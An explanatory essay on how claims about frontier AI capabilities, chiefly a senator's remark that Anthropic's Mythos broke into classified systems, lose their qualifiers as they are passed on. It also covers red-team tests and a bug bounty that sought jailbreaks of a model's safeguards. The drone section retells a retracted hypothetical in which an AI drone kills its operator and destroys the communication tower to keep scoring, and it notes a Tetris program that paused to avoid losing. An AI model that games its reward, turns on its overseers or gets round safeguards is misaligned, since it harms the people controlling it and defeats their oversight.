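# Unverified claims about frontier AI capabilities and their influence on policy and regulation

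## What counts as an unverified claim about an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability claim is a statement that a model can do, or has done, a particular task under some conditions. Companies make such claims when they release a model, officials and lawmakers make them in hearings and interviews, and unnamed sources make them to reporters. A claim is unverified until someone independent has seen the evidence and confirmed it. Confirmation of claims about hacking, weapons or national security may take months or never happen, and governments often have to respond in the meantime. In June 2026, for instance, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", which the public had no way to check.

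Mythos is a family of models from Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 and kept it off general sale because it was skilled at finding and attacking software flaws. The company instead gave access to members of a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Firms such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, were to use the model to repair flaws before attackers found them. Two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, came out on 9 June. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is the public version, and separate AI systems called classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, went only to approved users. Version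 5.1 of each followed in September, with Mythos 5.1 still limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Version 5.2 of each came out in November.

Claims about these models borrow some vocabulary from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working way to use that flaw, so finding a vulnerability does not by itself provide an exploit. Anthropic's examples include a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. The company also reported that Mythos Preview chained several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel to take an ordinary user to complete control of the machine. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A red-team exercise is an authorised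 attack on one's own systems or safeguards to find weaknesses. This term causes confusion because a model can be used in the attack or be the target of it. "The red team got through" means different things if an agency is using Mythos to attack its own network than if Anthropic is paying people to attack Fable's safeguards.

### The parts of a capability claim

A complete capability claim has five parts: the model and version, the task, the test conditions, the result, and the baseline for comparison. Test conditions include the access, tools, time, information and human help the model had.

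In an invented example, the engineers of a model called Heron 2 report the following results. The internal version of Heron 2, which has no safeguards, wrote working exploits for 6 of 40 catalogued vulnerabilities in a mail server. It had the source code, 48 hours for each vulnerability, and a copy of the server with the defences switched off. An engineer restarted it whenever it stalled. Heron 1 had managed none of the 40, and two professionals working under the same conditions managed 15.

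A press officer could shorten this to "Heron can hack mail servers" without writing anything strictly untrue. Readers would misunderstand the result in different ways depending on which details the press officer left out.

| Part left out | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Model and version (internal, no safeguards) | Any paying customer can do this today |
| Task (exploit catalogued vulnerabilities) | Heron discovered the vulnerabilities itself |
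| Test conditions (source code, no defences, an engineer on hand) | Heron could do the same to a defended server across the internet |
| Result (6 of 40) | Heron succeeds whenever someone asks |
| Comparison (Heron 1: none; professionals: 15) | Six is a triumph, or six is feeble, according to taste |

Omissions can also understate what a model can do. A critic who quotes "6 of 40" without the 48-hour limit makes a time-limited result look like the most the model could ever do.

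Real announcements have the same gaps. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems and put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent $2,000 on without solving them. When the company released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems that October, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow supplied that kind of figure, writing in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. If both figures cover the same set of problems, it tried more than 3,700. The success rate doesn't diminish the 372 solutions, but it matters a lot to someone wondering whether the system would solve their own problem.

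Human help is probably the easiest test condition to leave out of a claim. Outside mathematicians vouched for OpenAI's May 2026 result on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but said it would have been less convincing if people had not cleaned up the model's work (Scientific American, *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

A claim can also describe a broader ability than the one tested. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes criteria, which a test can measure directly, from constructs, such as "intelligence", which it cannot. Accuracy at arithmetic is an example of a criterion. The guide criticizes companies for testing criteria but making claims about constructs, as when they present a good score on multiple-choice science questions as "graduate-level reasoning". It recommends asking exactly what a company claims, what it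 tested, and whether the two match.

### Can, tends to, did

Four kinds of statement about a model are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that it can do X, that it tends to do X, that it did X in a test, and that it did X in the real world.

One documented success is enough to show that a model can do something under those conditions. One failure shows much less, since better tools, a different prompt or more time might have changed the outcome. A claim about a model's tendencies is about how often it does something, so it requires many runs in which nobody steered the model towards the behaviour. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 showed a low level of deception and other misaligned behaviour is a claim of this type, and is not evidence of how well the model can hack. Similarly, a model that breaks into a server because its operators told it to has shown that it can, but not whether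 it would do so unasked.

The best evidence of an event in a test is the test log, which the tester holds. If the event happened outside a test, the owner of the affected system holds much of the evidence, and the developer may never see it.

Anthropic's Glasswing announcement makes two kinds of claim within a few lines. The first, that AI models "can surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, is about ability, and checking it requires a comparison with skilled humans. The second, that Mythos Preview "has already found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", is a count of past events, which an auditor could check flaw by flaw. These flaws were in real software that people use every day, so calling the work "only a test" would understate the finding. But Anthropic was examining the software itself, and finding a flaw in an operating system is different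 from breaking into somebody's computer. "Broke into" can describe either an authorised exercise or a criminal attack, so a claim that uses the phrase needs to state its test conditions.

### Levels of verification

The least verified claims are bare assertions. In September 2026 OpenAI told reporters on a press call that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The company had not yet published the proof, The Next Web reported. OpenAI said a computer had certified it, according to Scientific American. A certificate that outsiders cannot run is still an assertion, though it is more specific and would embarrass the company if it were wrong.

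A developer's claims are easier to check when it publishes a model card, its own report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's model card for Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Readers can look for missing test conditions and for claims that go further than the numbers support, but they cannot see the runs that the developer left out.

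Inspection by an independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests models or investigates incidents, partly fixes that. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In more than 1,000 hours of work, they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards across the board. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period. Outside inspection is useful partly because it can produce less favourable results like this one. However, the release announcement reported the institute's finding in Anthropic's words.

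Reproduction means that other people independently get the same result. This is hard with a restricted model because most people who want to try have no access to it.

The highest level is a result that anyone can check, and the clearest recent case comes from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula in yes-or-no variables can be made true by some assignment of values. Each clause of the formula joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", and every clause must hold. Trying every assignment for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time, at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Researchers later derived the difficulty of many other problems from this hypothesis.

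On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false and published an algorithm its model had found. Fortnow gave the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside a factor that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, it is

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent is $n$ times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so for any $c$ the running time eventually drops below $2^{cn}$, which is enough for a refutation.

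OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof contains the theorem and every step of the argument as code, and a program called a kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the definitions and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed proofs by AI. Someone who follows it does not need to trust OpenAI's honesty or competence. They write the statement of the theorem in their own file, and a tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by several independently written kernels.

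A kernel cannot check whether the statement in the file means what people think it means. Bill Gasarch raised this risk in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, noting that Lean might verify a theorem other than the one intended. A person has to read the statement, and the computer scientist Szeider did so within a day. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the result, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Others also reproduced the result quickly. Anthropic released its own refutation, also formalised in Lean, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof, according to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

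The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but not that a model found it, how many attempts that took, or what help people gave. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal research model in its abstract, but this is documentation from the developer, like a model card. The capability claim therefore ranks some way below the theorem, which is at the top of the scale.

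### Unverified, false, exaggerated, secret

An unverified claim is one that outsiders have not yet checked, and it may still be true. OpenAI's announcements about Erdős problems show how such checks can turn out. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of the company, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from Erdős's list. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems, showed within days that the model had found solutions already in print, and Weil deleted the post. The claim was wrong about the task GPT-5 had performed, since searching the literature is useful work but is not solving an open problem. Seven months later OpenAI announced the new Erdős result, and Bloom and other outside mathematicians supported it, with Bloom signing the companion paper, according to Live in the Future. If the proof is correct, it was already correct before any of them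 read it, when the claim was still unverified.

A claim is exaggerated when it goes further than its evidence, which can happen even when its core has been verified. For example, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is correct, but it would be an exaggeration to say that computers can now solve hard logic problems faster. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity that the algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

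Secrecy limits who can see the evidence for a claim, but an agency can still confirm the claim thoroughly in private. Public claims can also go unexamined for years. Some secrecy is meant to be temporary. For vulnerabilities that were still unrepaired in April 2026, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details and promised to release the specifics once a fix was in place. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same hash. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic had that exact text in April. Until then, the hash shows only that the company committed itself to some text, not whether the flaw it describes is serious or real.

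### Who makes the claims, and what they can see

Developers have the most information about their models. They have the model without its safeguards, the logs of their own tests and the failed runs. They can also see some of what customers do. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models. Developers see far less of what happens inside a customer's network, and least of all if that network is classified.

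Rival companies can test publicly sold models, and they know from their own models what is plausible, but they can mostly only guess about a competitor's restricted model. They help most by getting the same result themselves, as Anthropic did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Customers and partners with special access, such as the Glasswing members, can speak with authority about their own software but little else.

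"Official" can refer to people with very different knowledge of a test. An engineer who ran a red-team exercise on a government network saw it happen and can say what access the model had at the start. The head of the agency has more likely been briefed on it. Lawmakers are usually a step further away. They hear from agency heads and company executives, often in closed session, so their public statements are secondhand reports, made by someone who did not observe the event and relies on another person's account. A lawmaker may repeat that account faithfully and still be unable to answer a simple question about the test conditions.

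Claims from anonymous intelligence sources are the hardest to classify. The source may have used the model directly or only read a one-page summary, and newspaper readers usually cannot tell which or ask the source. They depend largely on the reporter to ask how the source knew and to print the answer.

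## How the Senate statement about Mythos changed as it was passed on

At least two people had retold the story behind Warner's statement about Mythos before a magazine printed the statement. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, described a result. Warner gave a shorter account to a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, and The Economist quoted one sentence of it on 14 June. The following weekend, people posted on social media that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

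A reporting chain is the series of people and outlets that pass a claim from the observer to the public. Most links in this chain have dated text, which shows roughly where each change was made. There is no public record of the two earliest links, the test and the briefing.

### From the test to the hearing room

Nobody has published the date of the test. The NSA probably had Mythos Preview by mid-April, because Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source on 19 April who said the agency was among the organisations that had access but that Anthropic had not named. The test therefore most likely took place between April and early June.

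The date of Rudd's briefing is missing too. The Senate had confirmed him only on 10 March. *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026), a breakdown of the sourcing by the blogger The CyberSec Guru, describes his career as one in special operations rather than in signals intelligence or computer security. Rudd may have fully understood the result, but he presumably heard about it from technical staff, which would put another person in the chain before Warner.

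The four witnesses at the Senate Banking Committee's open hearing *AI and the American Dream* (2026) came from a technology trade association, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and AI Now, a research group critical of the industry. None represented the NSA or Anthropic, so none was in a position to correct Warner. Warner is also vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which is probably why he had heard from Rudd.

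The committee's page for the hearing has no transcript. The longest published version of Warner's remark is in a newsletter, Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*. In it, Warner first says "thank God it was Anthropic". He then recalls that the NSA's chief "came and said" that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and adds that it took hours, not weeks. After an ellipsis, he warns against relying on "a less ethical CEO" and on voluntary testing alone. The Associated Press (AP) quoted the central sentence in the same words in a story of 23 June, WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The wording of that sentence is therefore fairly secure, but the newsletter is the only source for the words around it.

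Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release. On 2 June President Trump had signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. Warner argued that a voluntary system had worked this time because the developer was careful, and that the next developer might not be. His argument depends on Mythos being dangerous in the wrong hands, but not much on whether the model started outside the network or testers had already let it in.

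The senator's praise for Anthropic also suggests that he was describing a test, since he would be unlikely to thank God for a company whose product had just broken into the intelligence agencies without permission. Someone who heard the whole remark could have guessed this, but someone who saw only the sentence about breaking in could not, because it does not contain the word "test".

In the newsletter's wording, Warner identified Rudd by office, not by name. The phrase "came and said" could describe a conversation with Warner alone or a briefing for a group of senators. Warner also gave no version number for Mythos.

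### From one sentence to "NSA confirms"

The Economist's 14 June article covered the government's 12 June export order, which had cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reproduces the relevant passage. The Economist wrote that AI is more powerful and versatile than encryption, then that Warner said Rudd "had told him" that Mythos broke into the systems. It reasonably filled in Rudd's name and replaced "this tool" with "Mythos", and it kept every step of the attribution. But the passage used the quotation to illustrate how powerful the technology is, and did not mention Warner's argument about testing.

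Few people seem to have noticed the statement for several days. Black & White Path's *NSA Director Claims Anthropic’s Mythos Cracked Nearly All Classified Systems in Hours* described ten days of silence between the hearing and the burst of attention. The statement spread widely over the weekend of 20 and 21 June, often as a screenshot captioned "BREAKING: NSA confirms". According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, some users believed that Mythos had hacked the NSA.

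Shashank Joshi, the defence editor who wrote The Economist's article, responded on X. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* dates his response to 21 June. He stood by the quotation but thought it "would be a mistake to read that literally". He wrote that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". He had meant the line to convey how powerful the model was, and regretted printing it without caveats.

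Joshi was making an informed guess. He wrote "I think" and "surely", and he did not cite anyone who had seen the test. IBTimes UK nevertheless presented his guess as a debunking by "reporters", in the plural.

Joshi then posted an update citing a US official, who had told him that Warner "misunderstood the NSA director Gen. Rudd in this case". According to the official, Rudd did speak of "hours, not weeks", but he was describing a red-team exercise on internal networks, as many people had already assumed.

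The update is ambiguous. Warner's quoted words could describe a red-team exercise. The official may have meant that Warner mistook a test for a real attack, in which case "almost all" could still be right. Or Rudd may have described something short of a break-in, and Warner chose the verb himself. Joshi's post confirms the speed and the setting but leaves out how many systems were involved and whether anyone got into them.

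AP's 23 June story also cites an anonymous US official, who said that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies to run the tests through Project Glasswing, the restricted-access programme. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

| Version | Who acted | On what systems | With what access | Flaws found or exploited | How fast |
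|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, 11 June | "This tool", meaning Mythos | "Almost all of our classified systems" | Not stated | Exploited ("broke into") | Hours, not weeks |
| The Economist, 14 June | Mythos | Warner's words | Not stated | Exploited ("broke into") | Hours, not weeks |
| Viral posts, 20–21 June | Mythos, which some readers took for an intruder | The NSA's | Not stated | Exploited (a "breach") | Hours |
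| Joshi's caveats, 21 June | Mythos "alongside other tools" | Not stated | "Very particular conditions" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Joshi's official, in a later post | A red team using Mythos | "Internal networks" | Authorised; starting point not stated | Not stated | "Hours, not weeks" |
| AP's official, 23 June | Anthropic and intelligence agencies, using Mythos | "Highly sensitive and secure" government systems | Authorised; starting point not stated | Found; exploitation left open | Hours, to find certain flaws |

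"Hours" in the last column means the time it took to get into almost every system in Warner's version, but only the time it took to find some flaws, not to exploit them, in AP's. Rudd could have said "hours" about finding the flaws, and Warner could have applied it to breaking in. AP's official declined to claim that Mythos had exploited the flaws within hours, but did not deny that it had exploited them.

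### Corrections that disagreed with each other

The articles meant to correct the viral version differed on what had happened. Straight Arrow reported that the NSA had used Mythos to probe its own classified networks, and took Warner's comments to suggest that the model had got into them much faster than people would have. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) followed AP in distinguishing between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and added that "there is no claim that any real system was compromised". Read literally, Warner's statement did make that claim. Even an authorised red-team test can compromise a real system and cause harm.

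Virtual Uncle's article was written to correct earlier retellings, but it appears to have added two errors. It said the exercise took place in "replica environments" built to mirror the classified networks, but gave no source, and neither official mentioned replicas. Joshi's official spoke of internal networks, and AP's spoke of government computer systems. The newsletter also credited Warner with the comparison between AI and encryption, which Security Affairs quotes as The Economist's own.

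Online discussion also produced a weaker version of the claim. One commenter summarised Joshi's update as saying that testers who already had access to the classified network had worked faster with Mythos among their tools. That may be what happened, but Joshi's post did not describe the testers' starting access, and another commenter soon pasted its text to point out the difference.

Corrections also "often do not go viral" and may miss the people who believed the original, Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, told Straight Arrow. She was speaking from experience of such posts in general, and nobody seems to have counted how many people saw Joshi's caveats.

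### What remains unknown

Neither Warner nor The Economist's quoted sentence specified a version of Mythos. This gap is the easiest to overlook because several outlets filled it. The defence writer Martin Chomsky attributed the test to Mythos 5 in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, and VPNCentral did the same in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test*, crediting The Economist.

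The timing weakly suggests that the test used Mythos Preview, which the NSA had been using since at least April. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, two days before the hearing. If the test was run on Mythos 5 after its release, someone had two days to run it and write it up, and Rudd had to hear of it and brief Warner in the same period. However, Anthropic could have given the agency Mythos 5 before the release. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the agency lost the model later that month, so they must have had it by then. Which model was tested affects which published test results are a fair comparison.

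The starting access matters more. Classified networks normally have no connection to the internet, so whoever ran the exercise almost certainly had to give Mythos, or the people operating it, some way in. That could have been a laptop plugged into the network, an ordinary employee's account, or a copy of the source code. "Broke into" would mean something different in each case. Jake Williams, an adviser to the security research firm IANS, stressed in its *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) that an attacker has to be on the network to exploit anything.

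It is also unclear whether Mythos had human help in the exercise. Williams's colleague Adrian Sanabria told IANS that, on all the evidence so far, Mythos "needs to be directed by an expert to find significant security issues". Three days before the hearing, Curry (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that Anthropic engineers were working directly with NSA officials to show them how to use the model. That report concerned offensive operations, not this exercise, so it suggests only that expert help was available.

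It is also unclear what "almost all" is a share of. In a hypothetical agency with 200 classified systems, a red team that tests 10 and gets into 9 has breached 90% of the systems it tried and 4.5% of the systems the agency has. Either could be described as "almost all of our systems" in a spoken briefing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that the model had penetrated nearly every classified system "it was tested against". That is a sensible reading and a much smaller claim, but Warner's quoted words do not include the limit.

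No one has explained what the comparison with "weeks" is based on, either. It could be a human red team's time on the same systems, an earlier exercise, or a general sense of how long such work takes. It is also unclear whether defenders were trying to stop the attack, and whether "hours" includes the time people spent setting it up.

### How qualifiers get lost

A qualifier is a word or phrase that limits a claim, such as "almost", "in a test" or "according to". Qualifiers can disappear without anyone lying. The Mythos coverage has good examples of this, partly because so many outlets worked from the same sentence.

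The statement changed partly because people who retell something have less room than the person before them, and qualifiers seem expendable when the sentence still makes sense without them. The news app Inshorts publishes very short summaries. Its 21 June item, *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (Mishra, 2026), has "almost all" in the text but "all" in the headline. Warner probably shortened Rudd's account in a similar way, since a briefing on a security test would ordinarily cover scope and method, and one clause in a speech has no room for either.

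Outlets also substituted familiar verbs. "Broke into" became "breached" in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, "cracked" in one IBTimes UK headline and "penetrated" in Security Affairs. In ordinary news about computer security, a breach is something that criminals or foreign spies do to an organisation without permission. The word suggests this even when the same headline mentions a red-team test, as the one in Tom's Hardware did.

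Repeated claims also lose their attribution quickly. The Economist attributed the claim to Warner, who said he had heard it from Rudd. Security Affairs kept this attribution in the body of its article, but its headline stated as fact that Mythos broke into almost all NSA classified systems. Anyone who read only the headline would not have known that the claim was secondhand.

When people repeat only part of the attribution, they often keep the most impressive part. On the discussion site Hacker News, the user ricksunny, in *NSA director*, put Rudd's job title before the quotation and didn't mention Warner. Mishra wrote that Rudd "had said" it, and only afterwards mentioned Warner as the person he told. The viral caption then attributed the claim to the agency itself instead of its director. It also changed the verb to "confirms", which implies that the NSA had checked the claim and vouched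 for it, when the agency had made no statement.

Outlets added details to the statement as well as dropping them. Warner referred to "our classified systems", which from a senator would most naturally mean the whole government's, but in most headlines they became the NSA's. Security Affairs reported that the hearing was held by the Intelligence Committee. Black & White Path described it as a closed-door briefing, though the Banking Committee's notice listed it as open. Yellow's *Mythos NSA Hack Claim Goes Viral* called Mythos a "three-day-old" model, though Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April.

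Some of the additions were probably true. Tom's Hardware said The Economist had described a "controlled security evaluation", and VPNCentral said it had described an "authorized red-team evaluation". The CyberSec Guru, writing at about the same time, found no red-team detail in The Economist's account. Both officials later supported that detail, but until then readers would have thought The Economist had reported the exercise, when the detail came from somewhere else, possibly a good guess.

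### A simple model of the loss

Suppose that each person in a chain passes on a given qualifier with probability $p$, independently of what the others do, and that nobody puts a lost one back. After $n$ links it survives with probability

$$p^n.$$

If each link keeps the qualifier with probability $p = 0.8$, the qualifier survives four links with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The four links could run from the testers to Rudd, then to Warner, to The Economist, and to a post on social media. Although each link drops the qualifier only one time in five, the reader at the end is more likely than not to miss it. For the qualifier to survive all four links 90% of the time, $p$ would have to be about 0.974.

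Claims usually have several qualifiers. If a claim has five and each behaves this way, about two reach the reader on average. All five reach the reader only 1.2% of the time, and none do about 7% of the time. Two readers at the ends of separate chains will also tend to receive different sets of qualifiers, so they can honestly disagree about what was claimed.

The 0.8 is an illustrative figure that nobody measured for this case. The rate differs from link to link, and one low rate can outweigh several high ones. If three careful people each keep the qualifier 95% of the time, and a screenshot then includes it 30% of the time, the chance that it survives all four steps is about 0.26. Qualifiers also tend to disappear together, because someone who cuts a paragraph to a caption removes all of them at once.

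People sometimes restore a lost qualifier, as the outlets that mentioned a red-team exercise did. If each link that lacks the qualifier has a one-in-ten chance of restoring it, the chance that it is present after four links rises from 0.41 to 0.49. Starting a new chain helps more. AP's reporter went to an official instead of to The Economist, and the distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them appeared in print. But it is unknown how close that official was to the test, so the new chain might not be much shorter than the old one.

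### An experiment with chains of people

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier tested how a message about risk changes as people pass it on. The message was about triclosan, an antibacterial agent used in consumer products, which has both benefits and suspected harms. In each chain of ten people, the first read press articles about triclosan and then talked about it with the second, who talked to the third, and so on. The researchers recorded which pieces of information each person passed on and measured how risky each person judged triclosan to be.

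The messages became shorter and less accurate as they were passed on, and people at the ends of different chains heard noticeably different things about the same chemical. Participants passed on judgements of risk more reliably than facts. They adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, and the adjusted message then influenced the next person. In a computer simulation of this mechanism, small initial biases tended to grow more extreme, even if the original message contradicted them.

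In the model of independent losses, a qualifier's content doesn't affect its chance of surviving, which is 13% after nine conversations at $p = 0.8$. But in the experiment, what people kept depended on their opinions. Someone already worried about AI might forget "in a test" and remember "in hours", while someone who thinks that Anthropic exaggerates might do the reverse. The commenter who added prior network access to Joshi's update and the posters who added the NSA's confirmation fit that pattern, though there is no way of knowing what any of them believed beforehand.

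The experiment applies best to the early part of the Mythos chain, because Rudd's briefing and Warner's remark were spoken, and Warner, much like the participants, was retelling a technical matter outside his expertise. But a senator arguing for a law has reasons for choosing his words that a volunteer talking about triclosan does not. The study also does not estimate how often briefings to Congress go wrong.

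It applies less well from 14 June onwards. The participants talked from memory and could not look anything up, whereas anyone online could copy the quotation or search for The Economist's article. Posts also spread from one account to thousands at once, so a single early caption can shape far more retellings than one person in a line of ten. The words "broke into almost all of our classified systems" stayed the same in nearly every version, while the speaker, the setting and the headline changed. A reader who checked the quotation against The Economist would have found it accurate.

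## When many reports rest on one source

Many outlets carried Warner's sentence about Mythos, but nearly all of them got it from The Economist, which got it from Warner. The number of outlets is therefore very weak evidence that the event happened.

Two reports are independent if a mistake behind one would not also produce the other. Two bystanders who each see a car crash are independent witnesses. If only one of them sees it and describes it to the other, there is still only one witness. Two officials who have never met are also not independent if both read the same one-page summary.

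Circular reporting occurs, usually unintentionally, when several apparently separate reports all derive from one source. In its purest form, the claim returns to its source, as when an official tells a reporter something in confidence, reads it in the newspaper a week later, and cites the article as confirmation.

A reader can check whether several reports rest on one source by finding out who observed the event and, if the reporter did not, whom each report cites. The same check applies to each cited source, until the trail reaches someone who claims to have been there or stops. The number of separate endpoints matters more than the number of reports. A trail that stops at "sources said" is hard to count, because anonymous sources in two newspapers may be the same person. Outlets also copy each other without credit, and a shared mistake is often the best clue that they have.

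### The drone that "killed" its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of nearly 70 speakers at a two-day conference on combat aircraft held by the Royal Aeronautical Society in London in May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) is the society's write-up of the event. Its account of Hamilton's talk described "one simulated test" in which "an AI-enabled drone" was sent to destroy missile sites. Willison (2023) copied this account onto his blog on 1 June.

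DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* quotes Hamilton at more length. He said of the drone that "we were training it in simulation" to find surface-to-air missiles. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying them, but a human operator sometimes told it to hold fire, so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

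Vice ran the story that Thursday evening under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". It drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4, and Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. The trail from all of them leads to the society's write-up, and from there to one man's talk. (The Fox headline had the drone taking out a "control tower", and so did Channel 4's own summary a day later. Hamilton had said "communication tower". One may have copied the other, or two writers may have made the same easy slip.)

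Tracing the story would not have exposed the error, though, because tracing shows how many witnesses there are, not whether they are right. Hamilton said "we", so a careful reader who traced the story back to him would have found someone who appeared to have taken part and whose job fit the account.

On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment", he said, adding that the Air Force didn't need to run it to see that such a result was plausible. Nobody seems to have established who devised it. Full Fact looked into the origin for *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) and had no further details.

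The denial also comes from one source, the Air Force. Insider, Full Fact and Fox News all quoted the same spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, in almost the same words. Full Fact and Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator* (2023) got the statement directly from her. PolitiFact asked, heard nothing back, and cited Insider. Hamilton also worked for the Air Force. Full Fact and Channel 4 acknowledged that they could not check every simulation the Air Force might have run. Stefanek's explanation that Hamilton's remarks "were taken out of context" is hard to reconcile with his quoted words, which the first reports represented fairly. His own explanation, that he misspoke, fits them better.

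Even so, the retraction settles the matter about as well as anything except the Air Force's records could. The original story had one witness, and he withdrew it. If two engineers had separately described the same test, his retraction would not have affected their accounts.

The story was also easy to believe because software does behave somewhat like this. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about military AI, told DefenseScoop about a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before it would have lost. But he was sceptical that a drone would understand its situation well enough to turn on its controller, and his first reaction was to ask "what actually happened?" The plausibility of a report is a reason to investigate it, but does not count as a second source.

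### The chatbot that "taught itself" chemistry

Two months earlier, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut had posted that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed the chatbot to learn complicated chemistry, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then shared what it knew with anyone who asked. Gizmodo (2023) reproduced the whole post.

Murphy cited no source for his claim. An unnamed person told The Daily Beast, for its article *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom*, that Murphy had got the claim from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns about the harms of technology. This is very likely, because the transcript shows Harris and Raskin saying that language models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" and that ChatGPT was better at it than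 many AIs built for the purpose.

Murphy's version differs from theirs in two ways. Murphy wrote that ChatGPT "decided" to learn, but Harris had warned earlier in the talk that he was not calling the models "agentic" or saying that they had goals of their own. Murphy also wrote that the chemistry "wasn't built into the model", whereas Raskin had described it as "something that was just in the model", which people discovered only after the model's release.

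The claim is hard to trace further back than Harris's talk. He said he believed the discovery had been made the previous week, but he named no study. *Is GPT-3 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?* is one candidate, though the match is a guess. It compared a general language model with specialised chemistry software on many tasks. If this was the study he meant, the research was about how easily people could adapt a language model to chemistry, and the word "silently" was wrong from the start.

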